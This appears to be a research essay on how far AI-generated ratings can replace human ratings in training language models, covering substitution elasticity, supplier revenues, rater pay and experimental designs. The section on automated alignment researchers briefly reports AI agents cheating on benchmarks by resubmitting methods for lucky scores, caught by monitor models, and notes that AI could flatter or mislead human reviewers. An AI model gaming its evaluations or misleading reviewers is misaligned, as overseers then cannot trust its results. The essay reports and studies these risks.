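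AI-written rubrics are improving, partly because developers supply examples. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models without examples missed detailed clinical criteria, and that showing them rubrics for similar questions helped. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), text by a model scored an average of 7.6 under an AI's initial rubrics for scientific writing, while text by experts scored 3.4. Another model then used pairs of expert and AI texts to revise the instructions for writing rubrics, and by the fourth round the expert texts scored higher. People still provided the standard in that study, through existing examples of good work.

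Other methods need no human labels. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has an AI draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, and revise it after seeing how often sample answers pass each criterion. Its scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. Experts still provided the rubrics for that comparison, but testing a rubric generator takes far fewer rubrics than training a model.

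### AI agents as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide the strongest evidence that AI can do work beyond rating. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems to fix in small open models, such as deception, flattery and made-up claims. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, ran them and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. Each method was scored on three to five benchmarks, and didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

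The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human method closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

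The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the researchers couldn't. Each AI result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the lead is luck, but cheap repetition is a real advantage of AI. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. A full run of five agents costs about $960, plus computing for the training runs, while one human idea costs up to $1,200.

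In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The data consisted of about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. (Llama's comparisons had to teach much more than these ten behaviours, and the early version of Opus had already had some alignment training.)

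People still decided which behaviours counted as failures and chose or built the benchmarks. That work was essential because when the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. AI did some of the checking. Claude monitors read the agents' code before each run and later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

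In an earlier project, Anthropic had agents look for better ways to train a model on weak supervision. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct labels, for about $18,000. In both projects, the agents could measure success within hours. When no such measure exists, someone has to judge which ideas are promising, and in *TASTE*, AI models did this less well than experts. Current AI therefore seems able to take over much of the work of meeting a standard, leaving people with more of the work of setting it.

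### Predicting human judgement instead of asking

Some people argue that human input is necessary in principle, however capable AI becomes, because human values are the values people hold. An AI's behaviour fits those values only if people would endorse it after careful thought. An AI may know more about medicine than anyone, but it can't overrule people about what they want. Values also change, and new situations arise that earlier judgements don't cover.

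The reply is that an AI could predict what people would say. A committee that reviews a proposal is a physical system, and if an AI could predict its verdict well enough, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Relying on the prediction might even be safer, since an AI can flatter or mislead a real committee.

The argument from values shows that human judgement sets the standard, but not that anyone has to consult people about every case. Public support for a policy depends entirely on what the public thinks, yet a pollster can estimate it by asking a thousand people. But predicting a decision doesn't carry the authority of the decision itself. An accurate exit poll doesn't elect anyone, and a society may want people to approve an AI's principles even if it already knows what they will decide. Such approval will always require some human input, but it may take very little time.

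In some tasks, AI already predicts a group's judgement better than a member of the group does. Gan used a language model to score 19,265 descriptions of work tasks by how much execution they involve, and had four people score a random 200 of them. Gan then compared the model's scores and each person's scores with the average of the other three people's. The correlation with that average was between 0.75 and 0.81 for the model, and between 0.54 and 0.67 for the person left out. *TASTE* shows that such predictions can also be poor, so a developer has to test them for each kind of judgement.

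Testing the AI's predictions requires asking people. The AI should commit to its predictions before the developer draws a random sample of cases, and people should judge those cases without seeing the predictions. If n cases produce no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many predictions the AI makes, so the reply is right that people don't need to judge most of them.

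But the result holds only for cases like those in the sample. New kinds of situations need a new sample. So does a model that has trained against the predictions, because training pushes it toward cases where they are wrong. Both a real committee and a prediction of its judgment can be misled. Random samples are also bad at finding rare disasters. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 cases will probably not appear in a sample of 3,000.

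As part of deciding what counts as good, someone must also choose which human judgement to predict. People give different answers depending on how a question is worded, how long they have to think and whom they talk to first. A quick preference, a doctor's considered opinion and a citizens' panel's verdict are different targets, and being able to predict one accurately is no reason to choose it over the others.

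For some work, even a perfect prediction of human approval isn't enough. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-run alignment research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and so create false confidence that a model is safe. In that case, the committee would approve the flawed research, the AI would correctly predict its approval, and a random check of the prediction against the committee's verdict would find no discrepancy. More human verdicts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the committee's opinion doesn't determine whether a model is safe.

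## What spending, pay and hiring show about substitution

AI companies constantly choose whether to spend their own money on human or AI ratings. These choices cover far more tasks than any experiment, so in principle they should reveal the elasticity of substitution, σ, for rating work as a whole.

### The cost-share test

In the CES function from the first section, people's share of spending falls as AI ratings get cheaper if σ is above 1, and rises if σ is below 1. Rearranging the formula for the cheapest mix gives an estimate of σ:

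σ = 1 + (change in the log of AI spending relative to human spending) / (change in the log of the price of a human rating relative to an AI rating)

Suppose the price of AI ratings falls to a tenth of its current level while the price of human ratings stays the same. σ is about 1.3 if the ratio of AI spending to human spending doubles, and about 0.7 if that ratio halves.

Prices have moved as the test requires. Lambert says in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that the cost of human labour is roughly flat, while the price of a given level of AI performance keeps dropping.

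But the test works only if nothing else changes, and a lot has changed. AI companies now do more training, which raises spending on both kinds of rating. It may also change each kind's share, since larger budgets favoured the costly labels in Mallen and Belrose's experiment. The tasks are also harder, which probably makes human judgement more valuable. AI raters have improved, so the price of an AI rating understates how much cheaper the work has become. And people now do jobs that hardly existed in 2023, such as writing rubrics, which suppliers sell alongside ratings.

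These changes can reverse the conclusion. Take the case where AI ratings become ten times cheaper and AI spending halves relative to human spending:

| What else changed | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 |
| Each AI rating became ten times as useful | 0.85 |
| Harder tasks raised the weight on human ratings (α) from 0.5 to 0.82 | 2 |

### What AI companies spend on human data

The leading AI companies don't publish what they spend on human ratings or on AI ratings. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic's costs in 2025 were $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for computing. The other $2.9 billion would include human data, salaries and everything else.

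Estimates of the whole industry's spending on human data are rough. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reports guesses by investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for that year, nearly all of it from about five companies. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites a Time investigation that put spending at about $1 billion a year for each major lab, or only $5 billion for five labs. Chinese companies also buy human data, and the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

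The suppliers' revenues are better documented. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that this was 70% more than in all of 2025, and that 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Its 2025 revenue was therefore about $360 million.

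Surge AI, an older and larger supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters reporting cited in OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Mercor and Surge together account for less than $1.8 billion of that year's spending. The $10 billion estimate looks high, though it could be right if other suppliers and the labs' own hiring make up the rest.

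Sources disagree about the revenue of Scale AI, once the best-known supplier. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) gives $870 million for 2024, while SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* gives more than $1.4 billion. Scale then lost customers for reasons unrelated to AI raters. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company in June 2025, and OpenAI stopped using it because Meta is a competitor. Some of the growth at other suppliers probably comes from work that used to go to Scale.

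Mercor's own growth has been very fast. The table combines revenue estimates by the research firm Sacra with the company's statements about its contractors, as reported in Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*, in a post by two of its engineers, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*, and in a New York Times story reprinted as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026):

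| Date | Annualised revenue | Paid to contractors each day | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | – | over $1.5 million | over 30,000 |
| End of 2025 | $760 million | – | – |
| May 2026 | over $1 billion | over $2 million | over 30,000 |
| June–August 2026 | $2 billion | over $4 million | 30,000 |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion | – | – |

(The revenue figure for May is the engineers' own and refers to a point earlier in the year.)

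If these numbers are right, daily pay per contractor rose from about $50 to more than $130 in under a year, while the number of contractors hardly changed. Mercor would then be using contractors for longer hours or hiring more expensive ones. But "over 30,000" may be a round number that the company hasn't updated, and Mercor may not have counted contractors the same way each time.

A supplier's revenue also overstates what people earn. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the documents seen by The Information, reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Some of the rest pays for AI. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to its chief executive's post announcing its latest funding round, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

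To apply the cost-share test, we would also need to know how much AI companies spend on AI ratings, but that spending is part of their computing bills and isn't reported separately. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports in November 2026 that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If AI ratings are a constant share of computing spending, spending on them is growing just as fast. Mercor's annualised revenue also grew about fourfold in the first ten months of 2026, whereas Surge's revenue grew by at most 40% in 2025. The human share of spending on ratings could therefore have risen or fallen, so we can't even use the test to determine whether σ is above or below 1.

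### Cuts for general raters, growth for specialists

Hiring gives a clearer picture than spending. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of its data annotation team, according to Business Insider. xAI said it was scaling back general AI tutors and would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The same month, Wired reported that the contractor GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Wired also described internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train an AI system to do the rating.

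Of the market evidence, the Google case comes closest to showing directly that AI ratings replaced human ones. But the layoffs came during a dispute over pay and working conditions, and an intention to automate the work doesn't prove that the AI system was good enough to take it over. The xAI announcement shows that the company wanted a different kind of person, which could have happened without AI raters.

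General raters who kept their jobs had less time for each rating. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) recounts The Guardian's 2025 interviews with people who rated Google's AI products. One rater's time to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15.

Meanwhile, companies that supply specialists grew. Handshake, a recruiting company that moved into training data, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in April 2026, up from $550 million at the start of the year, according to the same publication's sources. Suppliers now recruit lawyers, doctors and mathematicians to write tasks and rubrics as well as judge answers.

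Pay varies enormously with skill:

| Work | Pay per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers (median) | $15 | 2025 |
| Copywriting for Mercor, as advertised | from $45 | by early 2026 |
| Poetry | $150 | early 2026 |
| Law, as advertised | $400 | October 2026 |

The median comes from a survey of 160 people reported in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The figure for poets comes from the news site AI Productivity, which also mentions a 24% pay cut for a group of data labellers. The figure for lawyers comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

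These gaps don't show that AI complements lawyers and replaces general raters, because an AI company has to match the high pay lawyers could get from clients. Changes in pay for the same work would be better evidence, but few such figures exist.

### Two kinds of human input

If AI replaces general raters but makes experts more valuable, a single σ for "human ratings" averages two very different numbers. Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues found this pattern with machinery in 2000, estimating that the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour in the United States was about 1.67 for unskilled workers and 0.67 for skilled ones.

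To see how this could work for ratings, suppose that general raters and AI raters are perfect substitutes for routine ratings, and that σ between routine ratings and expert work is 0.5. A developer with $200 begins by buying 100 routine ratings from people and 100 units of expert work, at a dollar each. AI then offers routine ratings for a cent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on general raters | $100 | $0 |
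| Spent on experts | $100 | $182 |
| Spent on AI raters | $0 | $18 |
| Total spent on people | $200 | $182 |

The developer gets more than three times as much oversight for the same money. General raters lose all their work, while experts get 82% more. Total spending on people falls by 9%, so someone who looked only at that figure might conclude that AI had changed very little.

The layoffs at xAI and the growth of Mercor fit this model. But the two groups are less distinct than it suggests, because conditions have also worsened for many professionals who write rubrics.

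The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this line of work for a 2026 feature, republished in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026). Almost all who worked for Mercor described projects whose demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. Katya, a writer, first earned good money writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. On a later, nearly identical project, she also had to find prompts that the model would fail on, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. A retail expert's time limit for each task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3½.

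Pay for human raters may have fallen because many graduates were looking for work, rather than because AI ratings became cheaper. A supplier can pay less when more people want work, regardless of what AI can do. In August 2025, Handshake found that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%.

### Training a replacement

Many of these workers believe they are automating their own professions. In the survey of data workers, 52% thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own. A screenwriter told Dzieza that an Emmy-winning director had compared the work to being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. Katya had lost her content marketing work to AI before Mercor recruited her to improve the technology.

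The most specific account comes from Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. *Human Resources Director*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* podcast from June 2026, reports that the models learned so quickly from her corrections that within about a week they no longer needed them. She later left for a job in sales.

Her experience suggests that expert work is often an investment. A company that buys a rating to measure this week's model has to buy another next week, but a correction that a model has learned doesn't need repeating, and a rubric can be reused. Spending on experts may therefore be high while companies build up a stock of tests and examples, and fall once they have enough. Today's spending would then overstate how much human work they will need later.

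Foody expects the opposite, arguing that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable because each occupation needs its own agents and tests. The United States has more than 800 occupations, and each includes kinds of work on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Models also lack information about how a particular company works, so each company needs its own tests. Foody has an obvious interest in this forecast because Mercor sells experts' services, but customers' spending has supported the forecast so far.

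Foody has also said that the simulated workplaces built by Deeptune, a startup Mercor bought in 2026, solve "the bottleneck to a frontier lab automating everything that people do". The two statements can both be true if automating one task leads AI companies to pay for human help with the next. According to 茄子, some researchers think such simulations could replace human feedback in some settings, while Mercor says experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

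Mercor's financial forecasts imply that contractors will receive a smaller share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44% of revenue in 2030, down from about two-thirds. Their total pay would still grow if revenue rose by more than about half. Sacra estimates that revenue grew by roughly that much between June and October 2026 alone. Higher margins could come from automation, but also from larger fees or from selling the same data to several customers.

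### More spending on people, with every old task automated

Total spending on human data can keep growing even if AI eventually replaces people in everything they do. Imagine that a developer pays people to rate one kind of work each year, and that by the following year AI can do the same rating for 1% of the cost:

| Year | Spent on people | What people rate | Spent on AI raters | What AI rates |
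|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | Chat answers | $0 | Nothing |
| 2 | $200 million | Legal and medical answers | $1 million | Chat answers |
| 3 | $400 million | Simulated office work | $3 million | Chat, legal and medical answers |

AI completely replaces people within each task after a year, but total spending on people still quadruples, and they receive more than 99% of the money in year 3. Someone who applied the cost-share test to these totals alone would probably conclude that AI is a poor substitute for people. The growth in spending depends on the developer continually finding new and more expensive work for people, and it would end as soon as AI could rate new kinds of work from the start.

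The record fits this story, but it also fits one in which people remain necessary for every difficult task and companies attempt more of those tasks. AI companies were still willing to pay for a great deal of human work in late 2026, so they evidently didn't think AI could supply everything they needed at a lower cost. The record also suggests that the work has moved towards specialists. To tell the two stories apart, we would need to follow one task for several years, hold its quality standard fixed, and see whether the people who rated it at the start were still needed at the end.

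## How to measure the elasticity of substitution

A developer can measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) by training the same model many times, each time on a different combination of human ratings (H) and AI ratings (M), and having experts judge the results. Combinations that produce equally good models lie on one isoquant, and its curvature gives σ. Spending records are not enough to measure σ because nobody held quality fixed while the mix of ratings changed.

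### A five-by-five grid

Suppose the developer picks five levels of each input, which makes 25 combinations. For each one, it draws that many preference pairs at random, trains a reward model on the labels, and uses it to train a fresh copy of the same language model. A panel of experts who supplied none of the training labels then compares each model's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote which. These win rates are invented:

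| Human ratings | 1,200 AI ratings | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 62% | 64% | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| 150 | 64% | 66% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| 200 | 66% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| 300 | 68% | 70% | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| 600 | 70% | 72% | 74% | 76% | 78% |

The five cells at 70% form an isoquant, and the marginal rate of technical substitution rises steeply along it:

| Change in human ratings | Change in AI ratings | AI ratings per human rating replaced | M/H midway |
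|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 300 | 1,200 to 1,500 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 300 to 200 | 1,500 to 2,000 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 200 to 150 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 20 | 14 |
| 150 to 120 | 3,000 to 6,000 | 100 | 32 |

(The last column uses geometric means.) Because the marginal rate equals the price ratio in the cheapest mix, we can calculate σ without any prices:

σ = change in log(M/H) / change in log(marginal rate)

Between the top and bottom rows, M/H rises tenfold and the marginal rate rises a hundredfold, so σ = log 10 / log 100 = 1/2.

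Real win rates would be noisy. Measuring a 70% win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 comparisons, or more than 50,000 for the whole grid. If the panel scored the cell with 120 human and 6,000 AI ratings one point too low, the 70% curve would cross that column at about 130 human ratings, and the estimate of σ would be 0.45. Fitting one curve to all 25 cells makes the estimate less noisy.

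The grid also has to cover a range where more ratings still help. *MolmoWeb* (2026), a paper on a web-browsing AI agent, reports that a tenth of its training data gave 85–90% of the full performance. If a grid started at that tenth, quality would be similar in every cell, and the two inputs would look interchangeable only because neither was scarce.

How the labels are combined also matters. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, and on both sets together. When every label counted equally, the mixture did no better than the human labels alone. They then learned a weight for each label from its effect on a small, carefully chosen target set. With those weights, the mixture beat either source alone. The same labels can therefore lie on different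 isoquants depending on how the developer uses them. A fair grid would use the best available method in every cell, including the cells with only human labels, because weighting also improved the results from human labels alone.

### Two cheaper tests

A developer can learn most of how quality depends on H and M by testing about eight combinations of the two. One test holds H fixed and raises M to see whether quality levels off. The other holds M at a high level and lowers H to see whether quality collapses, and at what level of H.

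The table shows what each case predicts, using the CES function from the first section with equal weights. The last row uses that section's precision example, in which all the AI raters share one error:

| Case | Quality with H = 100 as M rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 | Quality with M = 10,000 as H falls from 100 to 10 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 100, 550, 5,050 | 5,050, 5,005, 5,000 |
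| σ = 2 | 100, 433, 3,025 | 3,025, 2,661, 2,500 |
| σ = 1 | 100, 316, 1,000 | 1,000, 316, 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 100, 182, 198 | 198, 20, 0 |
| Perfect complements | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 10, 0 |
| AI raters share an error | 117, 142, 149 | 149, 59, 49 |

The last row shows why a developer needs both tests. As M rises, quality levels off, much as it does when σ is 0.5. But when H falls to zero, quality settles at 49 instead of collapsing. A developer who only raised M might conclude that human raters are always necessary, even though AI raters alone could reach any quality target up to 49.

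The first test is harder to apply to win rates because they always level off eventually, even with perfect substitutes. The developer should therefore raise M at two levels of H. If AI ratings can fully make up for missing human ones, both curves will approach the same ceiling. In the invented grid, the curves seem to approach different ceilings. If the pattern continues, adding AI ratings can't raise the win rate above 72% with 120 human ratings, or above 80% with 600.

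*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) reports something close to both tests, but with written training examples instead of ratings. Ashok and May used eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering, had GPT-3.5 write synthetic examples, and trained Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of human and synthetic examples. With the total held constant, replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually reduced performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. In sets of 5,000, models trained with just 125 human examples reliably outperformed models trained with none.

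They also added 200 human examples to synthetic sets of various sizes and estimated how many extra synthetic examples would have had the same effect. The median estimate was about 17,000 on the fact-checking dataset WANLI, but only 237 on FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, where performance had already levelled off. At the WANLI rate, a human example is the better buy if it costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one.

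These estimates depend on a fitted curve in which performance rises with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples. Such a curve never levels off, so it always gives a finite estimate, even if no number of synthetic examples would be enough. On one dataset of questions about fairy tales, the average estimate was about 282,000 synthetic examples. Ashok and May suggest this estimate is a sign that human data may allow performance that synthetic data can't reach.

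Human data sometimes adds little. In *MolmoWeb*, adding human demonstrations of web tasks brought limited and inconsistent gains, and the agent learned more from synthetic demonstrations than from human ones of the same tasks. The human demonstrations were less consistent. For example, people scrolled by varying amounts, while every scroll in the synthetic demonstrations was a full screen. There were also fewer human demonstrations, so this isn't a clean comparison.

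The closest evidence for preference labels comes from *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which trained a small classifier on 500 human labels and used it to label training data. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. This gives roughly two points on one isoquant, with AI labels replacing 50–80% of the human labels. Performance began to rise only after about 100 human labels, which suggests where the collapse might be. But two points aren't enough to determine how sharply the isoquant bends between them.

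### Human ratings hidden in AI ratings

When experiments count human labels, they often leave out the human work that went into the AI rater. In the study by Mallen and Belrose, the model that supplied the cheap labels had been trained on 8,000 correct ones. At the study's price of $1 each, those would cost $8,000, more than the $4,097 budget at which buying only correct labels became the best choice. So even where the study counted no correct labels, its results depended on them.

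Other studies have the same problem. The AI judges in *Skywork-Reward-V2* based their labels on human preferences, and a reward model trained only on verified human data helped select the rest of the data. Driss and colleagues learned their weights using target sets that contained at least 3,000 preference pairs, which aren't included in the 45,000. Most commercial AI raters also learned from human feedback during training.

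The human labels used to train an AI rater belong in H, the human input, if the question is whether AI could replace people altogether. A developer deciding how many ratings to buy next month can ignore them, because someone has already paid for them. A rater trained on 8,000 human labels uses a tenth of a label per rating if it produces 80,000 ratings, and a thousandth if it produces eight million. At the higher volume, the labels hardly matter unless the rater needs regular retraining.

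An experiment can estimate how much an AI rater depends on earlier human labels by comparing several versions of the rater, each trained on a different number of human labels for the task. It should also include tasks that nobody had labelled when the rater was trained. If the rater does much worse on those tasks, its apparent independence from human raters came from earlier human labels.

### Who judges the result

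Evaluating models with human ratings can favour models trained on human ratings. If crowdworkers prefer confident answers, a model trained on their labels will learn to sound confident, and other crowdworkers will rate it higher for that. Evaluating models with AI can likewise favour those trained on AI labels. Xia and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to judge their trained models. Ashok and May tested theirs on human-written questions. They also checked that human data still helped when the training and test questions came from different datasets, but people had written those test questions too.

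A small bias in the yardstick can change the conclusion. Suppose the yardstick in the invented grid understates the win rates of models trained on only 120 human ratings by 3 points. The model with 6,000 AI ratings would score 67% instead of 70%. More AI ratings could raise its true win rate to at most 72%, which this yardstick would record as 69%. It would therefore seem that no number of AI ratings could get a model with 120 human ratings to 70%, even though 6,000 are enough.

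The developer can avoid this problem by judging answers by their outcomes where these are definite, such as whether code passes tests or a forecast comes true. Elsewhere, experts with plenty of time and access to references are probably the best judges. The developer can also draw the isoquants twice, once with humans judging quality and once with an AI. If quality levels off at the same point both times, the choice of judge probably isn't the cause.

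Experts may not agree on what quality is, though. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists had similar training and used the same rubric, their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was only 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

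Some psychiatrists consistently gave lower scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and the third put more weight on cultural context.

A larger panel would fix this disagreement if it were noise. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, the average of 16 psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of 0.8. But that average might be a compromise that few of them would endorse, and it would change if the panel included more people from one school.

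Having every expert judge every cell removes the effect of differences in strictness. This design doesn't help if the AI rater favours one school of thought, because AI ratings will look like good substitutes to that school and poor ones to the others. The developer should therefore estimate an isoquant for each expert, or each group of like-minded experts, before averaging.

### Changing items and changing AI

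The main grid should use randomly chosen items. With routing, the people who remain as H falls work on the items where they help most, so quality falls more slowly than with random items. This is an advantage of routing, but it means that changing H changes the kind of items people rate as well as the number. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a method in which each item's chance of receiving a correct label depends on the budget and on the AI models' predictions. A developer interested in such methods should measure a separate isoquant for each and not combine them with the random grid.

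People can change the items too, as METR (2026) found in its experiments on whether AI makes software developers faster. Selection effects grew as developers came to expect more help from AI, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Some developers also said they attempted different types of task with AI agents. The designer of a grid can prevent this by fixing the list of items before the experiment starts.

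AI raters also improve quickly. If a developer works through the grid over a year, from the most human ratings to the fewest, the cells with the fewest will have the best AI rater. AI ratings will then look like better substitutes for human ratings than they were at any one time. The developer can avoid this by collecting all the AI ratings from one fixed version at the start, and can repeat the cheap tests when a better version appears.

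Observational studies can't hold the AI technology fixed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers through three generations of AI tools. Using all three raised the number of code changes developers saved by 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. From this drop in the effect and similar drops between other stages of development, the paper estimates that σ between AI output and human effort is 0.25. The effects grew as new models came out, so that single estimate covers several quite different technologies.

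### When the formula decides the answer

Suppose the developer had measured only the three points on the 70% isoquant with the most human ratings: 600 human and 1,200 AI, 300 and 1,500, and 200 and 2,000. Two smooth curves fit them almost exactly:

1,200/H + 12,000/M = 12

M = 1,181 + 5,400 × 0.389^(H/100)

On the first curve, which was used to generate the invented grid, reaching 70% takes more than 100 human ratings however many AI ratings are used, while on the second, about 6,600 AI ratings are enough with no human ratings. We can't tell from the three points which curve is right. But at 120 human ratings, the first curve requires 6,000 AI ratings and the second only about 2,900, so one more measurement there would distinguish them. A good test of any formula is to fit it without the cells that have the fewest human ratings and see whether it predicts those cells.

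A CES function with σ of 1 or below assumes that quality is zero if either human or AI ratings are missing. But developers trained good models on human ratings alone for years, so such a function can only describe training that uses both.

Li and colleagues, whose model of partial automation appeared in the first section, show how a formula can restrict the answer. They trained an image classifier under 80 combinations of settings and estimated how its error depends on the amount of data D, the number of training steps T and the size of the model S:

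error = c × (A/D^a + B/T^b + C/S^c′ + G)

With positive exponents, more of any input reduces the error. But σ between data and training steps then always lies between 1/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + b), so it can't reach 1. The invented grid has the same form with both exponents equal to 1, which is why σ is exactly one-half. Li and colleagues estimate these values, and acknowledge that the formula keeps them between 0 and 1:

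| Number of image classes | σ, data and steps | σ, data and model size | σ, steps and model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The table can't show that these inputs are complements, because the formula would have given values below 1 even if they were perfect substitutes. It is better evidence that extra data becomes a worse substitute for the other two inputs as the task gets harder. None of these inputs is human labour. Because task-level output is hard to measure, Li and colleagues assume that people and AI are perfect substitutes.

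The choice of units can matter as much as the formula. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ between computing power and researchers at four AI companies. It used 27 yearly observations of how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

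They then counted computing by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the latest models. The same data now gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Computing had become much cheaper, but the latest models had grown so much that each full-scale experiment had become more expensive. Counting ratings raises the same problem. An AI rating of a short chat answer and an AI rating of a day's work by an AI agent each count as one rating, but the second is far more expensive and difficult to produce.

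A single σ fitted to total human hours can also mislead, because it combines the execution and evaluation that Gan's model separates. It could be below 1 even if most of the work was easy to replace. A grid of ratings has this problem if people spend more time on instructions and rubrics in the cells with more AI ratings. The developer should keep that time the same in every cell or record it separately.

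In METR's calculator, as the first section mentioned, the answer barely depends on σ. Kwa (2026) explains why. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa treats coding and other research work as the two inputs of a CES function and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on each and that AI speeds up only the coding. Each value of σ then implies a different account of how code output rose eightfold:

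| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If σ is low, extra code is of little use without other work, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must have become 23 times faster at coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, extra code is more useful, but much of it comes from spending more hours coding. These effects almost cancel when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which happens to be close to eight. Increasing σ from 1 to 1.1 would raise the estimate by 0.2% if code output rises eightfold, but by roughly 16% if it rises a hundredfold.

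The estimate also depends much more on σ if it starts from coding speed. If we knew only that coding output per hour had risen eightfold, the increase in research output under the same model would be 2.2-fold for σ = 0.5 and 4.5-fold for σ = 2.

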